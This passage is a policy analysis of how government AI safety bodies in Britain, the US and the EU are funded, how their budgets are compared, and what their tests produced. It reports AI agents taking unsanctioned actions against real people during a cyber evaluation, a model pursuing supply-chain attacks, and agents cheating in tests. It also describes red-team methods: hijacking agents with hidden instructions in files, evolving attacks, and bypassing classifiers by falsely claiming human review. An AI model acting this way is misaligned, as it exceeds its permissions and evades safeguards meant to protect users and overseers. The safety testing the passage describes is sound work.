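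For this work the governor requested one permanent manager and a one-off $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). The committee's staff recommended approval in April 2026. The manager would also be the department's main contact with the attorney general, the emergency services office and another state agency. One person could coordinate a report on frontier AI but could hardly carry out the technical risk assessments as well, and the $360,000 would pay for extra help only temporarily.

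The same agenda covers a separate law that requires the state to write a guide to cooperation on AI and cybersecurity. Two departments requested a combined $1.125 million for that in 2026–27, about three times the one-off $360,000 for SB 53. This comparison is a little unfair because it omits the manager's salary and whatever the attorney general and the emergency services office spend on SB 53. But it suggests the $360,000 reflects a modest view of the technology department's role more than a lack of money.

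New York's RAISE Act instead places an oversight office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The amended act appears to let the department charge large AI developers in the same way. If it does, the office's budget will depend less on annual negotiations in the state legislature.

Illinois gave a narrower duty to an existing body, the department that licenses professionals. In August 2025 the state banned the use of AI to provide therapy, and the department enforces the ban with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It already investigates people who practise without a licence, so it probably needs few new skills. A state would find it harder to rely on existing staff to inspect frontier models.

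### Taxes, fees and audits

The AI Office, like California's technology department, relies on public budgets. The best argument for public funding is that the whole public benefits from preventing a disaster, and no developer can threaten to withhold the money. But politicians control the money, and they can be pressured. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. He can't cut the AI Office's budget, but the European governments that help to set it may not want a trade dispute. Legislators also find it easy to create a duty in one law and leave the funding for later.

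Fees would make developers pay for their own supervision. The EU already does this under the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission charge very large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee, and the column for fee-funded staff in the Commission's financial statement for the amendments is empty. Developers could easily afford one, since the pay bill for the two enforcement teams is less than 0.003% of Alphabet's turnover. A fee could also rise with the number of models, without taking money from other public programmes.

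Companies can challenge fees in court, though, as Meta and TikTok did with theirs under the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected this. A regulator of frontier AI would also have very few companies to charge, so it might hesitate to take action that could drive one of them out of its market. Fixing the formula in law reduces that risk because a company then can't bargain over its payment or withdraw it after a critical finding. Developers have much more control over voluntary support, such as the credits they offered to Britain's biosecurity lab.

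Audits that companies buy themselves cost the regulator least and bring in specialists it could not hire at civil service rates. The AI Office's first requests asked developers about independent outside evaluations, so it clearly expects to use them. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues found this in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

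Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was for Gujarat's factories because there are far fewer qualified auditors, and dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than smoke. The common fund would still suit AI. Developers could pay into it, and the regulator could choose the auditor for each model and repeat some of the tests. This would give the AI Office more testing than its own staff could do, but the office would still need people who can repeat a test properly, so the problem of pay and recruitment would remain.

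## How national figures are compared, and where comparisons fail

The published comparisons of AI safety funding rank the EU AI Office alongside research institutes, although it is mainly a regulator. These comparisons date from 2024, before most of the current budgets existed, but newer figures have the same problems.

### The 2024 comparisons

The fullest comparison is a table by the Centre for Future Generations (then called the International Center for Future Generations). Its researchers searched public documents and interviewed people to look for the initial funding of six governments' AI safety institutes. They listed £100 million for Britain, $10 million for the United States, €46.5 million for the EU and $37 million for Singapore, and marked Japan and France as "unclear". The table leaves out countries that had not yet announced much detail, so Canada's C$50 million appears only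 in the text.

The researchers labelled the EU and Singapore sums as set-up funding. The British entry is more misleading because it pairs £100 million with a promise of funding until 2030. A reader who divides that sum by the six years from 2024 to 2030 gets less than £17 million a year, about a quarter of the £66 million AISI was allocated for 2025–26.

In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used the table to rank countries in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*. It found that the US had announced less than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. But the ranking compared a short-term American sum with totals that mostly covered several years, so the US was likely to come last. The group also compared yearly amounts, and on that basis called American funding "middling at best".

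The EU had not said how long its money would last, so the group assumed five years to get a yearly amount. That makes €9.3 million a year, or about $10 million at the exchange rate of the time, the same as the American centre's budget. If the EU had meant the money for a single year, its budget would have been about five times the American one. Canada's C$10 million a year was worth only about $7 million. The yearly figures therefore clearly support the claim in the group's title only for Britain.

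The group's better argument was that American companies spend far more on AI than companies elsewhere, so an American institute has more to keep up with. The group also pointed out that Tom Brady, a retired American football player, earned nearly four times the institute's budget from his job at Fox. This shows how small the budget was, but it doesn't help compare it with other countries' budgets.

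*National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, from OMFIF, a think tank that works with central banks, has a shorter table covering only the US, Britain, Japan and Canada. The table lists a single American figure of $10 million beside Canada's five-year total.

All three comparisons are now out of date. AISI has yearly figures, the Trump administration has asked for $27 million for the American centre, and Canada has promised its institute a second C$50 million. Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025, according to the personal website hey.paris. The American centre's $10 million a year is far below AISI's budget but above Canada's figure of about $7 million and Australia's $6 million, so the centre is no longer last and may never have been.

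### Making two figures comparable

A fair comparison starts with the period:

*yearly amount = total ÷ number of years*

Averaging a budget over several years assumes even spending, which is rare in new institutes. Australia's institute has A$3.5 million for its first few months and about A$8.8 million a year after that. Financial years also start at different times. The American fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, so half of it fell in the British year when AISI had £66 million and half in the next, when £60 million was planned. The best British figure for that American year is therefore the midpoint, £63 million.

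The next step is to convert the currency:

*dollar amount = local amount ÷ units of local currency per dollar*

Exchange rates change, so a table needs to use one date for all its conversions. OMFIF converted Britain's £100 million to $127 million in 2024. At the rate CNA used in October 2026, £0.7472 to the dollar, the same £100 million would be $134 million, and AISI's £66 million is about $88 million.

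Economists often use purchasing-power rates instead, which adjust for differences in prices between countries. These suit spending on local salaries and offices, while market rates suit spending on computing power, which costs much the same everywhere, and on researchers who could easily take a job abroad. AISI spends money on all of these, so neither rate is exactly right. The choice makes little difference for Britain, where a purchasing-power rate of about £0.68 to the dollar would give $97 million instead of $88 million. It matters much more for India, where a rupee buys roughly four times as much as the market rate implies. The Indian institute's $2 million or so might be worth $9 million in local salaries but only $2 million in imported chips.

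Then both figures need the same scope:

*comparable amount = total × share spent on the chosen purpose*

If nobody knows the share, calculating a low and a high figure is better than picking one. The choice of scope can even turn a rise into a fall. Federal Budget IQ reported that NIST's main research account rose by $392 million in 2026, while NIST (2026) reported that it fell by $13.25 million. Both are right, because Federal Budget IQ included $405.3 million for local projects that members of Congress had chosen, and NIST left them out to show what had happened to its own laboratories.

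The figures should also come from the same stage of the budget process. Where past accounts show how much of its money a body usually spends, a budget can be turned into a rough forecast of spending:

*expected spending = budget × share normally spent*

It is safer to compare the American and British budgets and label them as budgets. NIST committed 75% of its AI money in 2025, which might reduce the American figure from $10 million to $7.5 million. But it would be unfair to adjust only the American figure, and AISI's actual spending has not been published, so its share can't be calculated.

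Anyone adding up several announcements also has to remove the repeats:

*new money = announced money − money already promised*

Checking for repeat announcements of the same money matters when a government claims to have increased its spending. AISI's £240 million, for instance, was also part of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The check doesn't affect a comparison of yearly budgets, because the number of announcements doesn't change how much testing is funded this year.

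Support in kind needs a price before anyone can add it to cash:

*value of support = cash + (quantity in kind × what the recipient would have paid per unit)*

*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes the lab as having "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". The companies' £200 million is credits and model access "rather than cash" (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*), so a table of government funding should show £100 million. A table of the lab's resources could show more, but not necessarily £300 million. If the lab would have paid only half price for the credits and model access, they are worth £100 million to it, and its resources total £200 million. Computing time that a government provides from its own machines belongs in both tables, because taxpayers paid for it.

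### Allowing for the size of a country

The last step is to divide by some measure of size:

*scaled amount = yearly amount ÷ size of the country, economy or industry*

The table measures AISI's $88 million and the American centre's $10 million against each country's population, GDP and private AI investment. It uses rounded populations of 69 million for Britain and 342 million for the United States, and rounded GDPs of $4 trillion and $31 trillion. The private AI investment figures, $4.5 billion and $109 billion, are for 2024 and come from Stanford University's AI Index.

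| Divided by | Question it answers | Britain | United States | British figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | How much testing and research can the body buy? | $88 million | $10 million | 9 |
| Population | What does it cost each resident? | $1.28 | 3 cents | Over 40 |
| GDP | How much of its income does the country devote to this? | $22 per $1 million | 32 cents per $1 million | About 70 |
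| Private AI investment | Does public spending keep up with the country's AI industry? | $20 per $1,000 | 9 cents per $1,000 | Over 200 |

The unscaled funding figure is the best measure of what an institute can do. Testing a frontier model costs about the same in a small country as in a large one, and everyone who uses the model benefits from the result. Funding as a share of GDP is more useful for judging whether countries share the cost fairly.

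Government funding relative to private AI investment is the trickiest measure. It makes Britain look 200 times as committed as the US partly because Britain has a small AI industry, and a country with hardly any AI companies could rank first with a tiny institute. It also fits AISI's work badly, since many of the models AISI tests come from American companies. The measure is more useful for tracking a single country over time. If private investment doubles and the testing budget stays the same, the testers are probably falling behind.

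Scaling by government budget shows how much priority a government gives to the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of its budget that Britain spends on AISI. That looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion and American federal spending is roughly $7 trillion, so AISI's £66 million corresponds to about $340 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. The two budgets are also hard to compare, because British public spending includes schools and local services, which American states and cities mostly run from their own budgets. Even $340 million is over 30 times what the centre receives, so IFP's broader point still holds.

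### One British figure and four American ones

Even without scaling, people can honestly report very different gaps between Britain and the US. AISI's £66 million, or $88 million, is each of the following:

| American figure | AISI's budget as a multiple | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the most that NIST could spend on expanding its AI work through the centre in 2026 | 8.8 | Yearly budgets of two testing bodies |
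| $15 million, the same sum plus half of a two-year loan | 5.9 | Money available to the two bodies in a year |
| $28 million, the 2027 request in NIST's slides | 3.2 | A British budget and an American proposal |
| $55 million, the minimum for AI research across NIST | 1.6 | One institute and a whole agency's AI research |

The ratio of 8.8 is the fairest answer to the usual question of how the two governments' funding for their testing bodies compares, but it depends on the years used. With the £63 million that matches the American fiscal year, the ratio falls to 8.4. Using NIST's own figure of $11 million for the centre's budget as well would lower it to 7.7.

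*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. That matches AISI's planned £60 million for 2026–27, or about $80 million. The previous year's £66 million and NIST's $11 million give the same ratio because both are 10% higher, so a reader who checked the claim with the wrong pair of figures would still find it correct.

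Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports a smaller gap, with AISI receiving "almost six times" the American centre's funding. The gap is smaller because Transformer, like IFP, counts part of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The loan is spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, and Transformer adds $5 million of it to the centre's $10 million for 2026. The total is a reasonable guide to what the centre can afford now, but a weaker measure of commitment, because the loan runs out after 2026 and any repayment would have to come from later budgets. IFP notes that the fund lent the money for a narrower purpose than the centre's current remit.

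Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. If its budget is about six times as large, it has up to twice as much money per employee. Some of the extra money probably goes to higher pay, and some to computing and outside research, so comparing budgets alone would overstate the difference in the number of people doing the testing.

The ratio of about 3 uses an American figure that Congress has not approved, and it compares different years. Over the months of the American fiscal year 2027, AISI's plan comes to £60 million, almost exactly three times the $27 million that the centre would receive. If AISI also gets £40 million a year of its extra £120 million from April 2027, the ratio rises to 4. The gap could therefore widen even if Congress grants the full request, and would be far wider if it doesn't.

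The 1.6 figure is the most easily misunderstood. It is a correct comparison of AISI with NIST's AI research, but much of NIST's $55 million pays for standards and measurement, which AISI mostly leaves to others. A fair comparison would also count AI spending at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and at the bodies that write British standards, but no published budget gives that total. Both 1.6 and 8.8 are arithmetically correct, so an American official could quote the first to play down the gap and a campaigner could quote the second to emphasise it.

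### How errors spread

Other figures are wrong. Currency signs cause many of the errors, since several countries call their money dollars and news sites reformat one another's stories. For example, the Bloomberg story by Reid gives AISI's extra funding as "120 million euro". A reader who converted that at about $1.19 to the euro would get $143 million, when the true figure was about $161 million.

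Reid also reported a separate 120 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, though HM Treasury had announced £60 million for the fund and another £60 million for a procurement scheme. The story therefore contains two sums of 120 million, only one of which relates to AI safety, and someone compiling a table could pick the wrong one.

OMFIF's table correctly lists Canada's institute at C$50 million (US$36 million), but its text has "$50m" without naming the currency. International readers who take this as US dollars will overestimate the budget by 39%. Australian writers naturally use "$" for their own dollars too. For example, hey.paris gives the A$29.9 million for Australia's institute as "$29.9 million", which is 51% too high if read as US dollars.

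In other cases, an article's summary contradicts its details. The opening summary of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* lists £200 million "invested" in the biosecurity lab and £160 million for two cyber projects. The body correctly describes the £200 million as credits from AI companies and lists £60 million and £70 million for the cyber projects, a total of £130 million.

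Reports of the American centre's budget have the same problem. Cummings (2026) wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, on a grant-search company's website, that the centre had "just received" $55 million, its largest allocation ever. Later in the article she correctly split the sum into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other NIST research, noting that the centre's share was the same as in the previous two years. A month earlier, Almeida (2026) had written on the same site that the centre "received $6 million in Senate appropriations", which was at most a proposal. Someone relying on this site could report that the centre received either $6 million or $55 million for the same year.

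Comparisons can also fail when a source confuses a minimum with a maximum. ARI left "up to" out of its letter about the centre's $10 million, but elsewhere wrote that the law allots "up to $55 million" to NIST's AI research, when the law sets that sum as a minimum. Someone checking only the numbers would miss the second error, because the $55 million figure is correct.

These writers had little reason to mislead anyone about the sums, and most of the mistakes can be found in a minute by adding up the parts, dividing the dollar figure by the local one to see which exchange rate the writer used, and checking the words in front of the number. A misleading figure is harder to catch after someone else has copied it without its context. The Center for AI Policy's ranking, for example, contains no outright error, but it treats a start-up grant as a total and uses the resulting rank in an argument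 about American leadership.

### What official statistics can isolate

Official statistics avoid many of these problems, but they have no category for AI safety. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects figures on government research budgets and sorts them by broad aim, such as health, energy, defence or the general advancement of knowledge. AISI's money could reasonably go under several of these. Research statistics are also broken down by scientific field, but there a study of how to control AI agents is classed simply as computer science.

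The OECD's definition of research also complicates comparisons because it excludes routine testing and the enforcement of rules. Most of the AI Office's work would therefore not count. AISI's development of new tests clearly qualifies, but running an established test on each new model may not. Statistics that strictly followed the definition would leave out some of the work that governments most want from these bodies.

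These figures are still useful for showing what share of a government's research spending goes to an institute, because they follow common rules and measure total research spending fairly reliably. AISI's £240 million, for example, is about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the same four years. Money that crosses borders also need not be counted twice. Budget figures count research under the government that pays for it, while spending surveys count it where the work takes place. Germany's €100 million for LawZero would therefore be German in the budget figures and partly Canadian in the surveys.

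In 2021, OECD researchers searched the descriptions of publicly funded projects for terms related to AI. A similar search for words such as "alignment" or "interpretability" would be the most promising way to find safety research inside general science budgets, including the American NSF's. It would miss projects that describe the same work in other words and include some that mention safety only to please the funder, so someone would have to read a sample to estimate both errors. Few governments publish their project descriptions completely enough for a worldwide count.

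National AI budgets are a worse guide. According to the personal website veda.ng, South Korea's 2026 budget includes 10.1 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI. This is industrial policy funding, not the safety institute's operating budget, as the site rightly warns. Counting it as safety funding would put South Korea far ahead of every other country. If safety received 0.2% of it, the same share as in India's AI mission, it would get about $14 million, but there is no good reason to think that India's share is typical. A national AI budget is useful for comparison only if it has a separate line for safety, as India's does, or for a named institute, as DSIT's research plans do.

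### What a usable figure must state

A figure can be used in an international comparison if it comes with all the facts in the table. AISI's allocation for 2025–26 and the American centre's ceiling for 2026 do, but AISI's extra £120 million does not.

| Fact | AISI, 2025–26 | American centre, fiscal 2026 | AISI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and currency | £66 million | Up to US$10 million | £120 million |
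| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 | Not stated |
| Budget stage | Department's allocation | Limit set alongside an appropriation | Budget announcement |
| Recipient and purpose | AISI's continuing work | Expansion of NIST's AI work through the centre | AISI, with no breakdown |
| Who pays, and in what form | DSIT, in money | Congress through NIST, in money | Treasury, in money |
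| Overlap with other figures | Separate line in DSIT's research budget | Part of NIST's $55 million | "Additional", according to the Treasury |

A converted figure also needs the exchange rate and its date, so that readers can recover the original amount. If a fact is missing, the compiler can make an assumption, as the Center for AI Policy openly did with the EU's five years, but should show the result under at least one other assumption.

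## What the institutes and grants have produced

AISI's budget is about eight times that of the American centre, but the difference only matters if it produces more useful work. Both bodies have published a good deal about the tests they run. There is less evidence that the tests have changed anything at an AI company, and most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### AISI's tests and tools

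In May 2024, AISI reported that its technical team had just over 30 researchers. By the time DSIT (2026) published its annual report for 2025–26, AISI had over 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

AISI's technical staff roughly tripled, but its pace of testing apparently didn't. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports 16 models tested in the year to November 2024. At that pace, AISI would have passed 30 by late 2025 without hiring anyone. But DSIT's figure of "more than 30" may be a cautious minimum, and the number of models is a poor measure of work because testing one properly now takes much more effort.

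AISI's early methods included automated quizzes with hundreds of questions, attacks by experts, and trials that measured whether AI helped novices with potentially harmful tasks. By 2026 it was also sending AI agents into simulated computer networks to see whether they could complete a multi-step cyberattack. It found that agents can solve harder tasks when they have more computing power. Spending more on computing is therefore one of the clearest ways a larger budget improves the work, because an institute that spends too little could underestimate how dangerous a model is.

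Many of AISI's 2026 evaluations dealt with cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Ministers can use this estimate as a rough guide to when attackers will have today's best capabilities without any company's safeguards. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

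AISI's testing has also gone wrong. By late September it had disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in the incident, and described how AISI had tightened its test security. Any assessment of what AISI's funding has produced should count the incident as a negative result, although the analysis may help other testers avoid a similar one.

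AISI's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for testing AI models, which it released in April 2024. Ilott and Leung wrote that other governments and some leading developers were using it within seven months. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests and tools for reading the long records that AI agents produce. Some alternative to Inspect would have existed without public money, because METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had already built a testing system called Vivaria. But METR later moved to Inspect, which suggests that AISI's version was better or at least easier to maintain. A shared tool also makes it easier for one group to repeat another's tests.

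According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that safeguards had improved and that protection varied between companies, but that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. The UK government promised in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that the findings would inform policy decisions. It is hard to trace a particular decision to a report like this, since ministers were hearing similar things from many people.

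### The American centre's work and joint tests

The American centre's published work covers a narrower range. In March 2026, NIST gave its advisory committee slides listing the centre's work on general capabilities, national security risks, Chinese models and attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The centre's publications included two pieces on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and a study of how agents cheat in tests.

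To test agents, the centre built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. Its testers then tried to hijack the agents by hiding instructions in the material they had to read. The testers also built a system that repeatedly modifies an attack and keeps the versions that work best, and used it to show that standard security tests often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. A company that relies on a fixed list of known attacks could therefore think its product is safer than it is.

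The centre also writes guidance for other testers. By March it had issued draft guidance on automated evaluations and published work on statistical methods and on monitoring models after release. It had also received about 400 responses to a request for information on securing AI agents. The guidance is voluntary, so its value depends on how many testers follow it.

NIST's slides don't include a staff total for the centre. Transformer estimates that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that estimate refers to technical staff, the American centre would have around 30 people, and the 34 posts in the 2027 request would roughly double that number.

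Some of the most informative tests have been joint ones. AISI and the American institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. In July 2025 members of the international network published a joint test of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Singapore, Japan and other countries with smaller institutes took part. These institutes can do useful work without a budget as large as AISI's, by checking how agents behave in languages that British and American testers might neglect.

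Joint exercises also help with differences in the institutes' methods. These differences make all these results less useful, because a model can look riskier in one country's tests than in another's. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of a common standard between Britain and the US, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI can't publish all its results because some contain sensitive material, so outsiders can't always compare them with other institutes' results.

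### Flaws that companies fixed

The best evidence that government tests change products comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

In July 2025, testers at the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of that computer and impersonate the customer on websites where the customer had logged in. The testers first thought the flaws were useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them, but combining them with an agent hijacking attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

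From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some showed how to get malicious inputs or outputs past OpenAI's moderation. The company changed its products, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden requests or answers. AISI then attacked the new version. By the end, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

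Government testers also got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they later built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This redesign is probably the most valuable change on either company's list, because it may stop a whole family of jailbreaks. When a company blocks only one, people who want to misuse the model can usually look for another.

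The government publications confirm these accounts but add little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both mainly refer readers to the companies' posts. CyberScoop also relied on the companies to describe the work. So although several reports describe the same fixes, there is really only one source for each fix.

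The companies also have reasons to praise government testers. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger American centre as part of a single national system of AI safety rules, which would be more convenient for OpenAI than a different law in each state. But admitting to specific flaws in a product on sale is unflattering, and government staff could easily have contradicted a false account, so it is reasonable to believe that the companies made these fixes. Their general claims that the work led to "meaningful improvements" or "materially improved" security deserve more caution.

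### Whether someone else would have found them

The flaws in ChatGPT Agent are the strongest case that government funding produced something that would not have happened without it. The American testers had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so OpenAI's own checks had already missed the flaws. Someone else might have found them later, since many companies pay outside researchers to report flaws and these were valuable.

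Research on ordinary software gives a rough idea of how often that happens. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that a second person independently finds between 15% and 20% of software flaws within a year. The same year, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied a collection of secret flaws and put the figure at about 6%. At those rates, most flaws that a government tester finds would have stayed hidden from everyone else for at least a year.

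This supports the claim that the testers' work was additional, but it also reduces the benefit. If OpenAI was unlikely to find a flaw, criminals probably were too, unless they were looking much harder. If many people would soon have found it, the government's contribution was mainly to get it fixed a few weeks sooner, though that could matter a great deal. Public testing is therefore most useful for flaws that attackers are more likely to find than the company is, perhaps because the attackers have more time or know more about weapons or hacking.

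It is less clear that AISI's work on biological safeguards added to what private testers would have done. OpenAI ran three test campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours and also used other outside testers. It gave AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their protections, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A private firm with the same access might have found many of the same weaknesses. OpenAI noted that criminals, who have no such access, would have struggled to find some of them.

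A private firm would find it harder to match what intelligence and defence agencies know about weapons and hostile states. The American centre leads a taskforce on AI testing that includes the National Security Agency and the energy department, so it can ask people who know which details would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, saying that its public bounty programmes are good at producing many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws. Neither company has shown how many of the government's discoveries depended on secret knowledge.

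The companies could test this fairly cheaply. Anthropic could give an old version of its classifiers to a private team that hadn't read the published descriptions of AISI's discoveries, along with the same documents and number of hours that AISI had, and count how many of the discoveries the team repeated. If the team found nearly all of them, the case for paying AISI to do this particular work would be much weaker.

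### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government intervened much more drastically in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This was not a success of government testing.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

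Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, and called administration officials on 11 June. The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

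The restrictions lasted until 30 June. By then, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The American centre tested the old and new safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by the Miami Herald, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve" the model. Mythos 5 returned only for a group of American organisations that the government had approved, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

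Private researchers found the flaw after government testers had examined the same product. The government contributed the legal power to stop the product's use and enough technical skill to check the repair. The Commerce Department's power over exports cost the centre nothing, but without the centre, officials would have had to rely on outsiders or Anthropic to decide whether the new safeguard worked.

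Anthropic might have strengthened the safeguard anyway, since Amazon had told it about the problem. But it considered the problem minor because the demonstration it saw had uncovered a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests, which annoys paying customers. Without the order, Anthropic would probably have made a smaller change and almost certainly wouldn't have taken the models down. If Anthropic was right about the risk, the 18-day suspension prevented little harm, but the government published no test results that would let outsiders judge.

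OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers that June. The Associated Press attributed the restriction to a request from the administration, rather than to a flaw that government testers had found. The case shows political influence on a release, but it is only weak evidence that testing led to the restriction.

### How DSIT would judge its own spending

Almost all of these accounts come from companies, governments and people close to them. An independent evaluation would be more convincing. DSIT (2025), then AISI's parent department, published an evaluation strategy under which evaluations should normally cost 1% to 10% of a programme's budget. For AISI in 2025–26 that would have been £660,000 to £6.6 million, enough for a serious study. DSIT also promised to list every evaluation on a public register and to require an outside steering group for new programmes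 worth over £40 million that go to its investment committee.

DSIT acknowledged that such studies are difficult. Research money usually goes to the proposals most likely to succeed, so the unfunded ones don't make a fair comparison. The number of projects is often small, and the benefits can take years to appear and may be widely spread. AISI is an extreme example because Britain has only one such institute, which works with a handful of developers.

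DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 places AISI's work under the aim of making technology trustworthy. The only key indicator it lists for that aim is the percentage of adults who say they experienced potentially harmful online content in a four-week period. AISI could prevent a serious cyberattack or waste its whole budget without affecting that percentage. A much better indicator would be the number of serious flaws that companies fixed after AISI reported them, along with how long each fix took. AISI and the companies could publish that total without revealing how any attack works.

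### What happened to the American centre in 2026

The American centre's troubles in 2026 are a useful test of whether money is the main limit on these bodies, because its annual allocation stayed near $10 million while its leadership, reporting lines and freedom to publish all changed. The table draws on the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, CNA and AISI's list of publications.

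| 2026 | Leadership and control | Testing and publication |
|---|---|---|
| April | A new director lost the job within days. At about this time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre | |
| May | | The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations in total |
| June | | Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations. It tested Fable 5's safeguards |
| July | | A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared on AISI's website |
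| August | | Congress was asking why the reports had stopped |
| October | The White House reportedly planned to take three senior officials | |
| November | The April director's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was acting director | The centre was still not publishing its research |

If the reports are right, the centre stopped publishing because officials told it to. A budget of $27 million or even $100 million wouldn't have changed that instruction. Under a publishing ban, Congress might never see the extra reports it would be paying for in NIST's 2027 request.

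Money could still limit the centre's other work, because a small staff can only test so many models and long tests of agents need a lot of computing power. The events of 2026 show that a stable budget isn't enough to keep a testing body producing public work, but not how much more it would have achieved with a larger budget.

The Kimi K3 assessment is an exception. AISI and the American centre found that the Chinese model was behind leading American closed models in cyber skills, and the finding came out a few weeks after the reported order. The administration may have been happy for the centre to publish results that reflected well on American companies, or it may have had no control over AISI's website. One report isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

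Critics object most to the White House's growing role. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and campaign group, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge.

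Others think that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument has some merit. A testing body in a standards agency can produce excellent reports that nobody with power reads. The Fable 5 case shows that its work matters more when senior officials need an answer quickly.

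The same case also supports the critics. The public learned the centre's verdict on the new safeguards mainly from Anthropic, which wrote that the testers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Without a published report, outsiders couldn't see what the testers had tried, what had failed or whether Anthropic had left out any reservations. Greater influence might justify some secrecy about how particular attacks work, but it doesn't require secrecy about the overall results. The extra money is also far from certain.

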